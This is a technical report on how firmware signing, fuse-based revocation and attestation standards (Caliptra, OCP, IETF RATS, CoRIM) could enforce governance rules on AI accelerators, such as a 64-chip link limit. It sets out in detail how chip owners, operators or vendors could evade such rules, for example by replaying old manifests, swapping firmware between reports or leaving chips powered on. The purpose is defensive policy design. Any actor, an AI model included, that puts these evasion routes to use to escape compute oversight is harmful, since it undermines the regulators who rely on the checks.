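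Caliptra can also check manifests in passive mode, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists this check as a firmware feature of version 1.2. In this mode, the chip's own firmware controls whether Caliptra receives a manifest and whether the chip acts on the result. CHIPS Alliance states that Caliptra 1.x can't enforce anything on the rest of the chip. A chipmaker can still use it as a second check alongside its own secure boot.

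### Changing owners

Nobody can erase a key burned into a chip's fuses, so fuses are a poor place for an owner's key if the owner may want to sell the chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes a way to tie a chip to an owner's code-signing key without burning the key into fuses. The tie can be temporary or last until the owner releases the chip.

To tie the chip to an owner lastingly, the owner's key is stored in a small record outside the chip, and a keyed hash protects the record from changes. The chip also keeps a count in a row of fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format* defines a LOCK command, which takes the count from even to odd and ties the chip to an owner, and an UNLOCK command, which takes it from odd to even and releases the chip. A third command, ROTATE, burns two fuses at once, so the chip stays locked or unlocked but the key behind the keyed hash changes.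 A copy of an old record should then be useless because its keyed hash no longer matches.

At start-up, the MCU checks for this record before the owner fuse. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, a locked chip takes its owner key from the record, even if the fuse contains a different one. An unlocked chip falls back on the fuse, and if that is blank too, it accepts any owner key. If the chip is locked and the record is missing or damaged, the MCU tries the chipmaker's chosen recovery procedure and halts if recovery fails. An owner therefore can't free a locked chip from its current key just by deleting the record.

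The scheme has separate keys for signing firmware and for authorising the lock. If an authority held the locking key, the owner could still sign its own firmware but would probably need the authority's agreement to release the chip to a buyer. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, by contrast, the manufacturer can endorse the next owner but can't unlock a chip that its present owner has locked. An authority in the manufacturer's position could veto buyers without being able to take chips away from anyone. OpenTitan also has settings in which the unlock key can't change the owner at all, which might suit a licence that ties a chip to one company.

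### Withdrawing approval

Firmware signatures don't expire, and the start-up checks ignore the certificate dates in a Caliptra firmware file. To withdraw approval from fully signed firmware, someone has to change the chip's fuses.

The usual method is the security version number. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* separates the number of the running firmware from the minimum that the fuses enforce. A device can run release 10 while its minimum stays at 7, so the owner can return to release 7, 8 or 9 if release 10 proves faulty. Whoever deploys the chip decides when to raise the minimum permanently. CHIPS Alliance calls this combination of strict minimums and freedom to roll back critical for the largest cloud companies.

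CHIPS Alliance requires each counter to support at least 64 values. If an authority withdrew approval once a month, and each withdrawal raised the minimum by one, a chip with only 64 values would run out in five years and four months. After that, nobody could withdraw approval by this method. The draft fuse map for version 2.1 sets aside 128 bits for the firmware counter, although CHIPS Alliance has marked the map as needing an update. If each step burns one bit, the counter would last ten years and eight months at the same rate. Either period might cover an accelerator's working life, but CHIPS Alliance expects people to use the counter sparingly, and a month with three urgent withdrawals would use three steps.

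The counter also can't block one release without blocking every release with a lower number. If release 9 breaks the rule and release 8 doesn't, raising the minimum to 10 blocks both, and the vendor has to reissue release 8's code under a higher number. The vendor chooses the numbers, so it could give a forbidden release the highest number the counter can reach, and no later minimum would exclude it. An authority would therefore have to approve the number along with the code.

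A fuse can also turn off the version check. CHIPS Alliance provides it for chipmakers that prefer to prevent rollback with a separate security chip, but someone with access to the fuses can burn it after the accelerator has left the factory. Chipmakers have to control who can program fuses in the field, and CHIPS Alliance lets them decide how.

Issuing a new manifest is a more precise way to withdraw approval. The signers remove one hash and sign the list again. They can do this every day, and it needs no fuses. But the owner's equipment supplies the manifest each time the chip starts, and the owner might keep supplying the old one.

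Suppose the old manifest has version number 5 and permits a firmware file that the authority now wants to ban. The new manifest has number 6 and leaves that file out. After the chip has run under the new manifest, the owner turns it off and on again and supplies the old one. Caliptra keeps no lasting record of the new manifest, and the signatures on the old one are still valid. If the minimum version in the fuses is still 5, Caliptra accepts the old manifest and the banned file runs again. If someone has raised the minimum to 6, Caliptra rejects it. A re-signed manifest therefore binds an unwilling owner only when it comes with a fuse change, so the limit on fuse changes also limits how often the authority can do this.

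Even this protection against replaying old manifests is fairly new. The documentation for version 2.0.1 of the runtime firmware lists a manifest version number as a possible addition that would use 32 spare fuse bits. The newer manifest format has a field for the number, and the 2.1 fuse map has 128 bits for the minimum version. On a chip that uses only the older format, an owner could replay any manifest whose signing keys are still valid.

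| Method of withdrawal | What stops working | How often it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one of the vendor's ECDSA keys | Everything the vendor signed with that key | Three times, if the vendor has four keys and keeps one |
| Raise the firmware minimum | All Caliptra firmware with a lower number | At least 64 times |
| Raise the manifest minimum | All manifests with a lower number | Up to 128 times, or fewer if the vendor sets a lower ceiling |
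| Issue a new manifest and leave the minimum alone | Nothing, if the owner reloads the old manifest | Any number of times |

None of these methods stops firmware that is already running. Caliptra checks a file when it loads the file, and a reset that leaves the power on skips the checks. If the owner updates part of the chip without restarting the chip and supplies no new manifest, Caliptra uses the latest manifest it has. An owner who wanted to keep using banned firmware could leave the accelerator on. The authority would need some other way to make the owner restart it, such as a deadline in a licence.

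### A share in the owner's key

A policy authority could take part in these checks through the owner's key, the vendor's signature, the manifest or a new key slot of its own. Sharing the owner's key requires the least from the chipmaker. The owner could keep its private key in a hardware security module that signs only when both the owner and the authority approve. Or the two could split the key mathematically, so that neither ever has all of it. Either way, the chip receives an ordinary signature.

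Caliptra 2.x may allow something simpler. The owner's identity on the chip is a hash of two public keys, one for ECDSA and one for a quantum-resistant algorithm such as ML-DSA, and the start-up code requires a valid signature from each. The owner could hold the ECDSA private key and the authority the other, so the chip would accept only firmware that both had signed. CHIPS Alliance doesn't suggest this arrangement, and each party's veto would depend on a single algorithm. If someone found a way to forge ML-DSA signatures, the owner could run firmware without the authority's approval.

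Chips built to the current specification could do this in subsystem mode. In passive mode, the owner's key protects only Caliptra's own firmware, so the authority could not control the 64-neighbour limit. The authority would need a share in the owner's manifest key as well as the main key. Otherwise, it would approve the manifest key once, and the owner could then sign any list of firmware without further approval.

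The owner is the party most likely to defect. It might leave the fuse blank on some accelerators, or lock a chip to a different key through ownership transfer, which takes precedence over the fuse. To prevent this, the authority would have to lock the shared key into each chip and keep control of the locking key. The vendor can't sign as the owner, but its choice of recovery procedure could let the owner get around the lock.

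The authority withdraws its approval by no longer signing firmware. The owner then can't install new firmware, including security fixes, but firmware that already has both signatures keeps working until someone raises the minimum version set in the fuses. The owner has little reason to do that, so the authority would have little control over firmware it has already signed. If it withheld its signature for long, the owner would be left running firmware with known flaws.

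### A condition on the vendor's signature

A government could instead tell the vendor to sign only firmware that meets the rule. Every Caliptra chip that has left the factory in its finished state already requires the vendor's signature on Caliptra's firmware, and the vendor can also require its own signature on manifests. The approach also works without Caliptra, on any accelerator whose secure boot checks the maker's signature on the main firmware. The authority holds no keys and deals with a few vendors, whereas sharing owners' keys would mean dealing with every cloud company that buys the chips.

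The condition has to cover the manifest. Otherwise, a vendor could obey an order about "Caliptra firmware" but clear the flag that requires the vendor's signature on the manifest, and the owner could then freely choose the accelerator's main firmware.

Here the authority depends on the vendor, which might sign forbidden firmware for an important customer or on another government's orders. The owner can't break the rule alone unless the vendor has already signed a firmware file or endorsement that allows it. But a vendor's signature is valid on every chip with the same vendor keys, so if the vendor lawfully signs firmware without the limit for customers at home, a customer abroad can copy the file and run it. The vendor could prevent this by burning different keys into the accelerators it exports, though it would then have to maintain two lines of firmware and keep the two kinds of chip apart.

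To withdraw approval of a release, the authority tells the vendor to stop signing it and to issue a replacement with a higher version number. The vendor can also revoke the key it used to sign the release, but that disables every other release signed with the same key. Both measures take effect only when the fuses on the owner's chips change. The boot-code certificates would at least show the authority which chips still accept the old release.

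### A signature on the SoC manifest

The manifest seems a natural place for an authority to sign, because it is a short list of exactly which files may run. The format has signature fields only for the vendor and the owner, but the vendor can endorse anyone's public key as its manifest key. It could endorse one whose private key the authority holds, and set the flag that makes this signature compulsory. Caliptra would then reject any manifest that lacked either the authority's or the owner's signature.

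This would work on chips in subsystem mode without changes to the hardware or the manifest format. CHIPS Alliance designed the separate manifest keys so that companies could keep their main keys out of daily use. It doesn't discuss giving a manifest key to an outsider, but the checks work the same way whoever holds the key. The authority would approve firmware for the accelerator without gaining control over Caliptra's own firmware, which should make the arrangement easier for vendors to accept than giving the authority a share in their main keys.

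This arrangement protects the authority well against the owner but very little against the vendor. Caliptra accepts any manifest key the vendor has endorsed, so the vendor could later endorse one of its own and sign manifests without the authority. An old endorsement with the flag cleared would have the same effect, and the owner could use it without the vendor's knowledge. The owner could also try to get around the manifest on an accelerator whose processors don't physically wait for the go bit.

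The authority can withdraw approval by signing a new list that omits the banned file, which is far more selective than revoking a vendor key. It then has to get the minimum manifest version that the chips accept raised, or the owner can load the old list again. If the authority refused to sign any new list, the accelerators would continue to run under the last one. One authority would be signing for a great many chips, and a manifest has no field for a chip's identity. To give one company permission that it refused to another, the authority would have to rely on the owner's signature to tell their chips apart, and on each chip having a fixed owner key.

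### A third key slot

The cleanest arrangement would give the authority its own signing key. The factory would burn a hash of that key into the fuses, and the start-up code would require the authority's signature as well as the vendor's and the owner's. Once the hash was in the fuses, neither the vendor nor the owner could replace the authority's key or sign in its name.

Existing chips can't require a third signature from an authority. That would take new fuses, a new field in the firmware file and a change to the start-up code, which nobody can alter after manufacture. The subsystem has several slots for the hash of the vendor's keys, but using a spare one for an authority's key wouldn't add a third signature. The chip selects one slot at each start, so the authority's key would be an alternative to the vendor's.

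The change also conflicts with CHIPS Alliance's terms for the design. The alliance says the reference code, including the circuit design and the firmware, "is intended to be adopted as-is, without modification". To use the Caliptra name for the subsystem, a chipmaker has to take the Caliptra core, the fuse controller, the MCU and several other parts unchanged. A chipmaker that added a slot on its own would lose the right to the name and much of the benefit of sharing a design that other companies examine and repair.

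That rule stops individual companies from making private changes, but the project can change the common design. It has already added the subsystem and new signature algorithms, so it could add an optional slot in a later version. Engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would help write it, and their employers make or buy the accelerators that a governance rule would restrict.

A chipmaker may be able to require a third signature without changing Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance publishes the MCU's firmware as a kit for chipmakers to extend, and expects the MCU's start-up code to vary between chipmakers. Its 2025 slides also describe the fuse controller as extensible for chip-specific uses. Caliptra can give the MCU the hash of the manifest it has loaded, and has commands for verifying signatures. A chipmaker could therefore store the authority's key hash in extra fuses and write MCU start-up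 code that halts unless the authority has signed the manifest's hash. Nobody appears to have built this. The MCU's later firmware can load another manifest without rerunning the start-up code, so that firmware would have to repeat the check, and the authority would have to inspect it before approving it.

In both versions, the vendor could evade the rule at the factory by leaving the authority's fuses blank or burning in a different key. In the MCU version, it could also write start-up code that skips the check. An owner acting alone would have few options short of a physical attack.

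Approval would also be hard to withdraw if a third slot only checked a signature on a file, since an old signature would stay valid. To prevent this, the chip could generate a fresh random number at each start and wait for the authority to sign it. A refusal to sign would then take effect at the next restart without burning fuses, and old signatures could not be replayed. However, a fault at the authority's servers could prevent a data centre from restarting its accelerators after a power cut, so cloud companies would have good reason to object.

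The designers would also have to decide what the start-up code should do when the slot is blank. If it skips the check, as it does when the owner's slot is blank, chipmakers could sell the same design everywhere and fill the slot only on chips that need a licence. An authority would then have to confirm that the slot was filled on every chip it licensed. If a blank slot stops the boot, no chip can start without the check, but every buyer in the world would need an authority's approval to turn on an accelerator.

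## Judging the evidence and acting on it

A signed report of an accelerator's firmware has no effect until something compares it with the expected firmware and then either lets the accelerator run or stops it. The Open Compute Project's attestation specification assigns both tasks to the platform, usually the server that the accelerator plugs into.

The platform must have its own root of trust and a verifier, which can run on the server's main processor, on its management processor, or on a separate device or service. Accelerators, network cards and drives are "attesters", and each provides evidence only about itself. A device that sits between the verifier and another device passes messages along without evaluating them.

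The verifier works out which devices are present, then checks each one's identity and signed measurements. If a check fails, the platform can admit the device anyway, repair it, isolate it or disable it. OCP doesn't say how the verifier should reach its verdict, though it lists some common tests. One is to accept a device's first report and look for changes after that. That test would be useless for a governance rule, because an owner could install the forbidden firmware before the first report.

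OCP also lets implementers decide whether to admit devices that can't attest, how to handle a certificate that expired while the device sat in a warehouse, and who may request attestations. Implementers could therefore let a policy authority request them, but the specification doesn't entitle that authority to a response.

### What a device has to report

SPDM has many optional features, so two compliant devices may not offer the same evidence. OCP's SPDM profile narrows the options by requiring a device to support SPDM 1.2 or later, answer challenges, sign its measurements and take fresh ones for every request. The device must also let someone request and install a new certificate. An authority would need this feature to certify the chips' keys itself.

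The measurements must cover everything that affects the device's security, including code and settings, and leave out data that changes often. This suits a cloud company better than a regulator. If the vendor kept the limit of 64 neighbouring accelerators in a separate settings table instead of the firmware file, it could argue that the table doesn't need measuring, because the limit has little to do with the device's security. A regulator would have to require chips to measure the limit wherever the vendor puts it.

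If someone opens a debug port, the measurements must reveal it. After a reset, the device must clear its old measurements, record that a reset happened and notify the platform, which repeats the whole check. OCP recommends that devices be able to answer at any time during normal operation, but doesn't require it.

The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* defines a common format for attestation reports. Every report contains the verifier's random number, the debug status and the measurements, with fields for each firmware component's hash and security version number. A device can also include the addresses of its reference values and of an independent review, such as one from OCP's S.A.F.E. programme.

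### Separating the verdict from the decision

In OCP's model, the platform both judges the evidence and acts on the result. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the Internet, separates these roles. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a verifier judges the evidence, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to give the device data, access or work.

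The verifier and the relying party each have an owner who sets their policy. One organisation can fill several roles, or several organisations can divide them. For example, a policy authority could write the verifier's policy while a cloud company ran the verifier, or the authority could run the verifier itself.

The result can reach the relying party by two routes. In the "passport" model, the device gets a result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who needs it. In the "background-check" model, the relying party collects the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The passport model would be convenient for a regulator, because one result could satisfy a customer, a network and an inspector. But the device's firmware may change soon after the verifier issues the result, so each relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept.

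The relying party treats the device as non-compliant until a good result arrives. An authority could likewise count a missing report as a failure.

### Publishing the approved values

A verifier usually gets its reference values from the vendor, which knows the firmware best. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes a common file format for these values, known as CoRIM. The draft of 1 November 2026 was in the IETF working group's last call for comments.

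A CoRIM entry identifies a type of device, or one particular chip, and gives the values that its report should contain. These can include a firmware hash, a minimum security version number and whether debugging is on. The CoRIM file can have an expiry date, and several organisations can sign it. An authority could add its signature to the vendor's file or publish its own. Because the verifier records who vouched for each value, its policy could require the authority's approval as well as the vendor's.

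CoRIM would let an authority do two things that it can't do with the SoC manifest, the signed list of firmware that a chip may load. It could approve a release for one company's chips and not another's, because an entry can name a single chip. It could also withdraw approval any number of times without using up fuses, because CoRIM lists the active entries separately. But both powers depend on the verifier using the authority's latest files, and neither stops a chip from starting.

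When the verifier compares a report with a reference entry, it ignores anything in the report that the entry doesn't mention, so if an authority published only a firmware hash, a chip running that firmware with its debug port open would still match.

Nvidia already shares reference measurements in CoRIM format for two networking products, BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7. It introduced attestation on them with SPDM 1.1, one version below what OCP's profile now requires.

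### Four conditions and three accelerators

To enforce the limit of 64 neighbours, an authority might set four conditions:

1. The hash of the accelerator's main firmware is on the approved list.
2. The firmware's security version number is at least 6.
3. The debug port is locked.
4. The hash of the owner's firmware-signing key matches the one on file.

An accelerator that meets all four can join a group of up to 64. If it fails only the version test, it may work alone for 14 days while the owner updates it. Any other failure means refusal. Here are three invented accelerators:

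| | Accelerator A | Accelerator B | Accelerator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main firmware | Release 22, listed | Release 21, listed | Edited release 22, not listed |
| Security version number | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Debug port | Locked | Locked | Locked |
| Owner-key hash | Matches | Matches | Doesn't match |
| Verdict | Admitted | Restricted | Refused |

Accelerator B runs release 21, which the authority once approved. Its limit still works, but release 22 fixed a serious flaw. A given file always has the same version number, so the authority could have excluded release 21 just by removing its hash from the list. Keeping the hash and raising the minimum version number instead lets the verifier distinguish outdated firmware from unknown firmware and treat outdated firmware less harshly.

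Someone has changed accelerator C's limit from 64 to 255 without changing the version number. The chip had no fixed owner key and didn't require the vendor's signature on the SoC manifest, so that person could sign a new manifest with their own key. The chip accepted the edited file at boot. The verifier detects the edit from the hash, and the mismatched owner key suggests how the file got past secure boot.

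The debug condition doesn't change these three verdicts, but it covers an attack that the other conditions miss. If the debug port is open, someone might change the limit in the chip's memory after the chip has measured the approved file, and the reported hash would still be correct. A report without a debug status should therefore fail too. Birkholz and colleagues treat a missing flag in CoRIM as unknown.

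CoRIM has fields for the first three conditions. The owner-key test is harder on a Caliptra chip because the chip's certificate shows that key only as part of a combined hash. If the combined hash didn't match the listed value, the verifier couldn't tell from the hash alone whether the key or another setting was wrong.

### Holding an accelerator in reset

The server's own root of trust can act earliest. The Open Compute Project's *Platform Security Overview* (2021), an unfinished draft, describes how the root of trust holds a device in reset, requests its measurements and compares them with a policy. The root of trust can then release the device, keep it in reset, try to repair it or alert an outside verifier. If the device resets later, the root of trust should be able to hold it and check it again.

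A device can't respond to attestation requests while it is completely off, so OCP lets it start its own processor and firmware while the server holds the main data connection in reset. The device should be able to report its attestation features within 15 seconds of receiving power. Accelerator C's edited firmware would run under this arrangement, but the server would give it no data to work on. Many accelerators also have direct links to other accelerators, and a designer would have to keep those closed too.

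OpenPRoT is an open-source firmware project for this kind of root of trust. Its software can request evidence from an accelerator over SPDM and judge that evidence on the server, without a network connection. OpenPRoT's *Attestation* lists four possible responses to a result: accept, reject, ask for more evidence or restrict use. The project leaves the policy for a particular use to whoever deploys the server. OpenPRoT's *SPDM* page requires implementations to follow OCP's attestation specification.

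The server's owner normally runs this check. It can keep accelerator C out of that server, but not out of another server with a different policy or none. The owner can also change the policy. Secure boot could prevent that if the policy were part of the signed firmware and the owner couldn't sign a replacement alone.

That condition is hard to reconcile with the Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, which requires designs to permit "complete transfer of ownership or control of the device". It also forbids manufacturers from keeping master unlock keys, backdoor keys or keys in escrow. A buyer who couldn't remove a regulator's key wouldn't have complete control, even though such a key differs from a manufacturer's backdoor. OCP does allow designs that require signatures from both the manufacturer and the customer, neither of whom may override the other. An authority could ask for a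 similar veto, though the specification provides for only those two signers.

OCP's 2021 draft has two less strict alternatives for devices that can't attest while in reset. The server can collect measurements after every device has started, or its management processor can pass requests from an outside verifier to each device. In the second case, the management processor needs no special trust because the devices sign their own responses. Both alternatives leave a period when unapproved firmware can run on a connected device.

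### Withholding work across a fleet

A cloud company can leave a refused machine switched on and simply give it nothing to do. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes such a system for the company's own data centres. Each machine has a signed policy that lists its roots of trust, the identity of each one, the firmware it should run and the measurements it should report. Just before assigning work, the service that schedules jobs checks the machine:

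1. The scheduler fetches the policy, which is stored on the machine itself, and checks the signature and a list of revoked policies.
2. It sends a random number to each root of trust through the management processor.
3. It checks the signed answers against the policy.
4. If they match, the machine gets jobs, user data and short-lived credentials for Google's network services.
5. If they don't, the machine gets no customer jobs, and an automated repair system tries to reinstall its software.

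The policies and revocation lists are already on the machines involved, so the scheduler doesn't have to query a central database each time. If it did, a fault in that database could stop work across the fleet. The company can still push out an emergency revocation quickly.

Google says most failures come from bugs in software updates. When failures rise during an update, the system stops the update and alerts an engineer. An authority should expect most mismatches to have the same cause. If it treated every mismatch as a violation, it would spend most of its time investigating faulty updates.

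The fleet operator runs this check and can use it to deny accelerator C jobs, customer data and access to other services. The check would also suit accelerator B, because a scheduler could give that chip only jobs that fit on one accelerator. Google's description mentions only passing and failing, so this restriction would be an addition. The scheduler cannot control an accelerator that somebody uses outside the scheduling system. It also enforces whatever policy the operator signs, so an operator that wanted groups of 255 could add the edited file's hash to the policy.

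### Refusing a device from inside a virtual machine

A cloud customer can make the decision instead. A confidential virtual machine is a rented computing environment whose memory is protected from the company that runs the server. If the customer adds an accelerator to it, the accelerator will have access to the customer's data, so the virtual machine has to check the accelerator first. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) defines a format for the evidence. In its architecture, a verifier outside the virtual machine must authenticate the device before the virtual machine trusts it.

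The operator's software carries the messages between the virtual machine and the accelerator, but SPDM protects their contents, so the operator can't forge an answer. The accelerator can also report on the connection it offers, but only after it has locked the connection's settings against changes by untrusted software.

The customer controls this check, possibly with help from an outside verifier. It can keep the customer's data away from accelerator C even if the operator wants to use that chip. Of the three places to enforce a policy, this one comes closest to treating the operator as an adversary. A customer could also choose a policy authority as its verifier, and a law could require customers to do so.

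But one customer's refusal doesn't stop the operator from giving accelerator C to another customer. A company that trains AI models on its own accelerators is its own customer, so it can skip the confidential virtual machine or run one that accepts everything. Poirier and colleagues also include a format for older devices that can't attest, which may contain little more than vendor and model numbers. This lets companies keep using existing equipment while they replace it. An authority would have to decide whether to allow the same grace period.

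### Putting the authority in the verifier's place

Now suppose a policy authority runs the verifier. It sends accelerator C a random number, receives a signed report that the operator can't alter, and finds the edited hash. Existing standards already support these steps.

The authority would need software that can read every vendor's evidence. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, point out that existing verifiers use separate code for each hardware platform, and that a bug in one platform's code can compromise the verdicts on all the others. In their design, the evidence identifies a small program for checking it, normally written by the vendor, and the verifier runs that program in isolation. Their versions for AMD's and Intel's confidential-computing processors took about as long as existing software or a few milliseconds longer. An authority could use this design to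 support many kinds of accelerator without maintaining all the code. It would still have to review each vendor's program, because a faulty or dishonest one could accept a forged report.

Operators may also worry about what the reports reveal. An attacker who read accelerator B's report would learn that the chip has a known flaw. The IETF architecture allows a device to require evidence about the verifier before sending its own, so the authority could first prove that its verifier runs software both sides have agreed on.

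The harder problems come from the operator's control of the building and the network. First, the operator may never ask the chip for a report. OCP allows a device to send evidence unprompted, but in SPDM the device waits for a request, and the request must pass through the operator's equipment. Second, if the authority's request gets through, the operator can discard the answer. The authority then can't tell a hidden violation from a broken cable. Third, the operator can accept the refusal and move accelerator C to a server that never contacts the authority.

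Fourth, an operator who knows when reports are due could restart accelerator C with approved firmware, send a perfect report, and then restart it with the edited file.

All of these get around the verdict even though it is still correct. In the IETF's terms, the authority has become the verifier, but the operator is still the relying party, which decides what happens to the chip. To bind an unwilling operator, the rule needs a relying party that the operator can't overrule. That could be a regulator that can impose fines, a customer that can withhold its business, or part of the chip itself.

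### Requiring regular reports

A law could require operators to send a report from every registered accelerator on a schedule, and treat a missing report as a violation. An operator would then gain nothing by failing to request a report or by discarding one. It would also have to explain the absence of any registered accelerator it kept permanently out of contact.

The technical parts mostly exist. The authority could publish one new random number each day for every chip to include in its report. Birkholz and colleagues describe this approach in the IETF architecture as an alternative to sending each device its own number. If 100,000 accelerators reported daily, the authority would receive an average of just over one report a second. At OCP's maximum size of 64 kilobytes each, the reports would total 6.4 gigabytes a day, which an ordinary server could handle.

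The standards don't create a duty to report, and OCP's 2021 draft treats reporting from a server to an outside party as out of scope. One possible route for such reports is Redfish, a standard for managing servers remotely. Google's additions to it let a verifier outside the machine request SPDM measurements through the management processor.

Regular reports would be less effective against an operator that switches firmware between reports. OCP's evidence format has optional fields for how many times a chip has started and how long it has been running. Suppose an accelerator reports 41 starts on 1 March and 43 on 31 March. It has restarted twice, and the authority doesn't know what firmware ran in between. If the count is still 41 on 31 March and the chip has been running for more than 30 days, nobody has restarted it to switch firmware. Somebody might have loaded new firmware without a restart,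 but OCP says the measurements should show that.

An authority would have to make these optional fields compulsory and check how each chip produces them, because OCP says a verifier typically can't confirm them. A higher restart count wouldn't prove cheating, since some devices restart when they enter or leave certain power-saving states. Requesting reports at random times would also help, provided the deadline is too short for the chip to restart with different firmware before answering.

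### Sending inspectors

An inspector can plug equipment into a server and query the accelerators directly, so the operator can't discard the request or the response. The inspector can test a random sample instead of every chip. If 100 of a site's 10,000 accelerators run edited firmware, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

With SPDM, OCP's evidence format and CoRIM, an inspector can request the necessary evidence and judge the reply. The inspector's access to the chip is less certain. OCP recommends, but does not require, that devices answer during normal operation. If a chip has to restart first, the operator could load approved firmware before it answers. The inspector also needs a connection that doesn't rely on the operator's management software. Inspections cover only the sites that the authority knows about, so an operator could still run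 accelerator C somewhere else.

### Making approval expire

An expiring licence could restrict accelerator C wherever it is, because the chip itself would enforce it. The IETF architecture includes a similar mechanism, a timer in a protected part of a device that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh results about the device's health. The timer is meant to counter malware that stops a device from restarting to install updates.

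An accelerator chip could send its evidence with a random number it had generated. If the four conditions held, the authority would sign a result containing that number, and a protected part of the chip would check the signature and start a 30-day countdown. When the countdown ended, the chip would restart and keep its main processors from running until it received a new licence. A restart alone would achieve little, because the same firmware would load again.

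The countdown needs a clock that the owner can't change, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments don't have one. The chip could count its own running time instead, but it would have to keep the count when it lost power. Otherwise the owner could reset the countdown by switching the chip off and on.

The length of the licence is a compromise. If accelerators renewed 30-day licences every day, they could keep working through an outage of about four weeks at the authority. But an accelerator that failed its check today could also keep running for almost 30 days. A one-day licence would stop it sooner, but a short fault at the authority could then shut down every licensed data centre.

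OCP's attestation specification has no command for delivering such a licence and doesn't require a device to stop when one expires. The existing kinds of expiry take effect outside the chip, so the accelerator can go on computing. When a CoRIM file expires, the verifier no longer has grounds for approving the firmware, and when Google's credentials expire, a job loses access to network services. Chipmakers would have to add the countdown and the licence check to the chip, in a part that the owner can't replace.

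## Extending the rule from firmware to workloads

An accelerator that accepts only approved firmware can still run almost any AI program. The firmware and its hash are the same whether the owner is forecasting the weather or training a model that a treaty forbids, so an attestation report wouldn't distinguish the two.

The limit of 64 linked accelerators is part of the firmware and applies whatever the chip is computing. But an authority may want a rule about workloads, the computations that an owner gives the chip. One example is a ban on using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without a licence.

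### Too many programs to check

CHIPS Alliance describes all of Caliptra's uses as control services, "useful to power on a system or start a task". It doesn't require Caliptra to process data as fast as the chip's connections deliver it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that an Nvidia H100 accelerator moves about 900 gigabytes a second over its direct links to other accelerators and about 3 terabytes a second to and from its own memory. A small security block could not inspect that much data.

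Checking the programs would be easier than checking the data, but there are still far too many programs. A server gives an accelerator its work as kernels, small programs that each do one job, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Petrie and Aarne guess that an accelerator might process 10 kernels a second, which would be about 26 million in a 30-day training job. The SoC manifest has room for 127 firmware images. Even if a chip used every entry, it would run about 200,000 kernels for each image that Caliptra authorised, assuming it started once that month. The real ratio could be much higher, because many kernels finish in less than a millisecond.

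An authority could in principle approve each distinct kernel once, since a training job repeats the same kernels, but this would achieve little. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work of training a model, running one, and doing plenty of ordinary science. Whether a job breaks the rule depends on how many multiplications it does, on what data, and across how many chips, and a list of approved hashes can't limit any of these.

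### Approving an enforcer

The authority could instead approve firmware, or a separate processor with its own firmware, that monitors the workload and enforces the rule. Secure boot and attestation would establish that the approved enforcer was running, and the enforcer would apply the rule to the kernels.

Suppose the authority licenses each of a company's accelerators for 5 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic at full speed would use that up in about 29 days. The scheme has six steps, and an outsider has to trust something different at each:

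| Step | What happens | What an outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write | The vendor writes code that counts operations and stops the chip at the limit. The authority reviews it and records its hash. | The review caught any bugs and back doors |
| 2. Start | Caliptra authorises the enforcer against the SoC manifest. | The signers, and the circuits that hold the chip back until the check passes |
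| 3. Count | The enforcer reads the chip's counters, kernels or network traffic. | The readings match the work the chip really did |
| 4. Stop | At the limit, the enforcer stops passing work to the main processors. | Work can't reach those processors another way |
| 5. Report | The chip attests to the enforcer's hash, and the enforcer issues a signed count. | The vendor's certificates, and that nobody has taken over the enforcer since start-up |
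| 6. Renew | The authority signs a new licence. | Whoever holds the licence key, and the chip's record of what it has already used |

The standards cover steps 2 and 5 well. Caliptra can sign on behalf of other parts of the chip, so the enforcer's hash and its count could both be traced to the same chip identity. But an outsider still depends heavily on the vendor. CENSUS, a security firm, tested attestation tools for confidential computing, including services from Intel and Nvidia. The main functions worked as expected, but they relied on firmware that outsiders couldn't verify for themselves. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) also concedes that hardware attestation only shifts the need for trust to the vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

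The standards help least with step 3, because an enforcer with exactly the right hash will still report a wrong total if its counter is wrong. The H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, network traffic and power use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest basis for enforcing a rule against a determined owner, because their designers meant them for debugging and firmware can access them. On a chip that ran only approved firmware, the authority could at least check that nothing in that firmware let the owner reset the counters.

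### Where the enforcer could sit

Firmware on the accelerator would be the quickest option. Nvidia's accelerators reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, one of which can reach everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. An enforcer there could observe the workload well and would be hard to disconnect. But the design is proprietary, and secure boot accepts only firmware signed by the vendor.

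A second candidate is the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the wider network. Cloud companies sometimes install their own, so an outside group could develop one without waiting for the accelerator's designer. It has access to the traffic between servers, but not to traffic on direct links between neighbouring accelerators.

The most thorough option is a separate processor that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. Petrie and Aarne call this an interlock. The interlock can treat the accelerator as a closed box, but it has to keep up with the accelerator. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's direct links would take computing work equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11%. Ansari says the published designs don't address how much routing everything through such a processor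 would reduce performance.

A limit on linked accelerators might need less from Caliptra than the other workload rules would. In Petrie and Aarne's sketch, enforcers exchange encryption keys before a job begins, and each gives its key only to approved partners, so an accelerator outside the group can't read the data it receives. The key exchange happens once per job, and Caliptra provides this sort of occasional service. Faster circuits elsewhere could encrypt the traffic.

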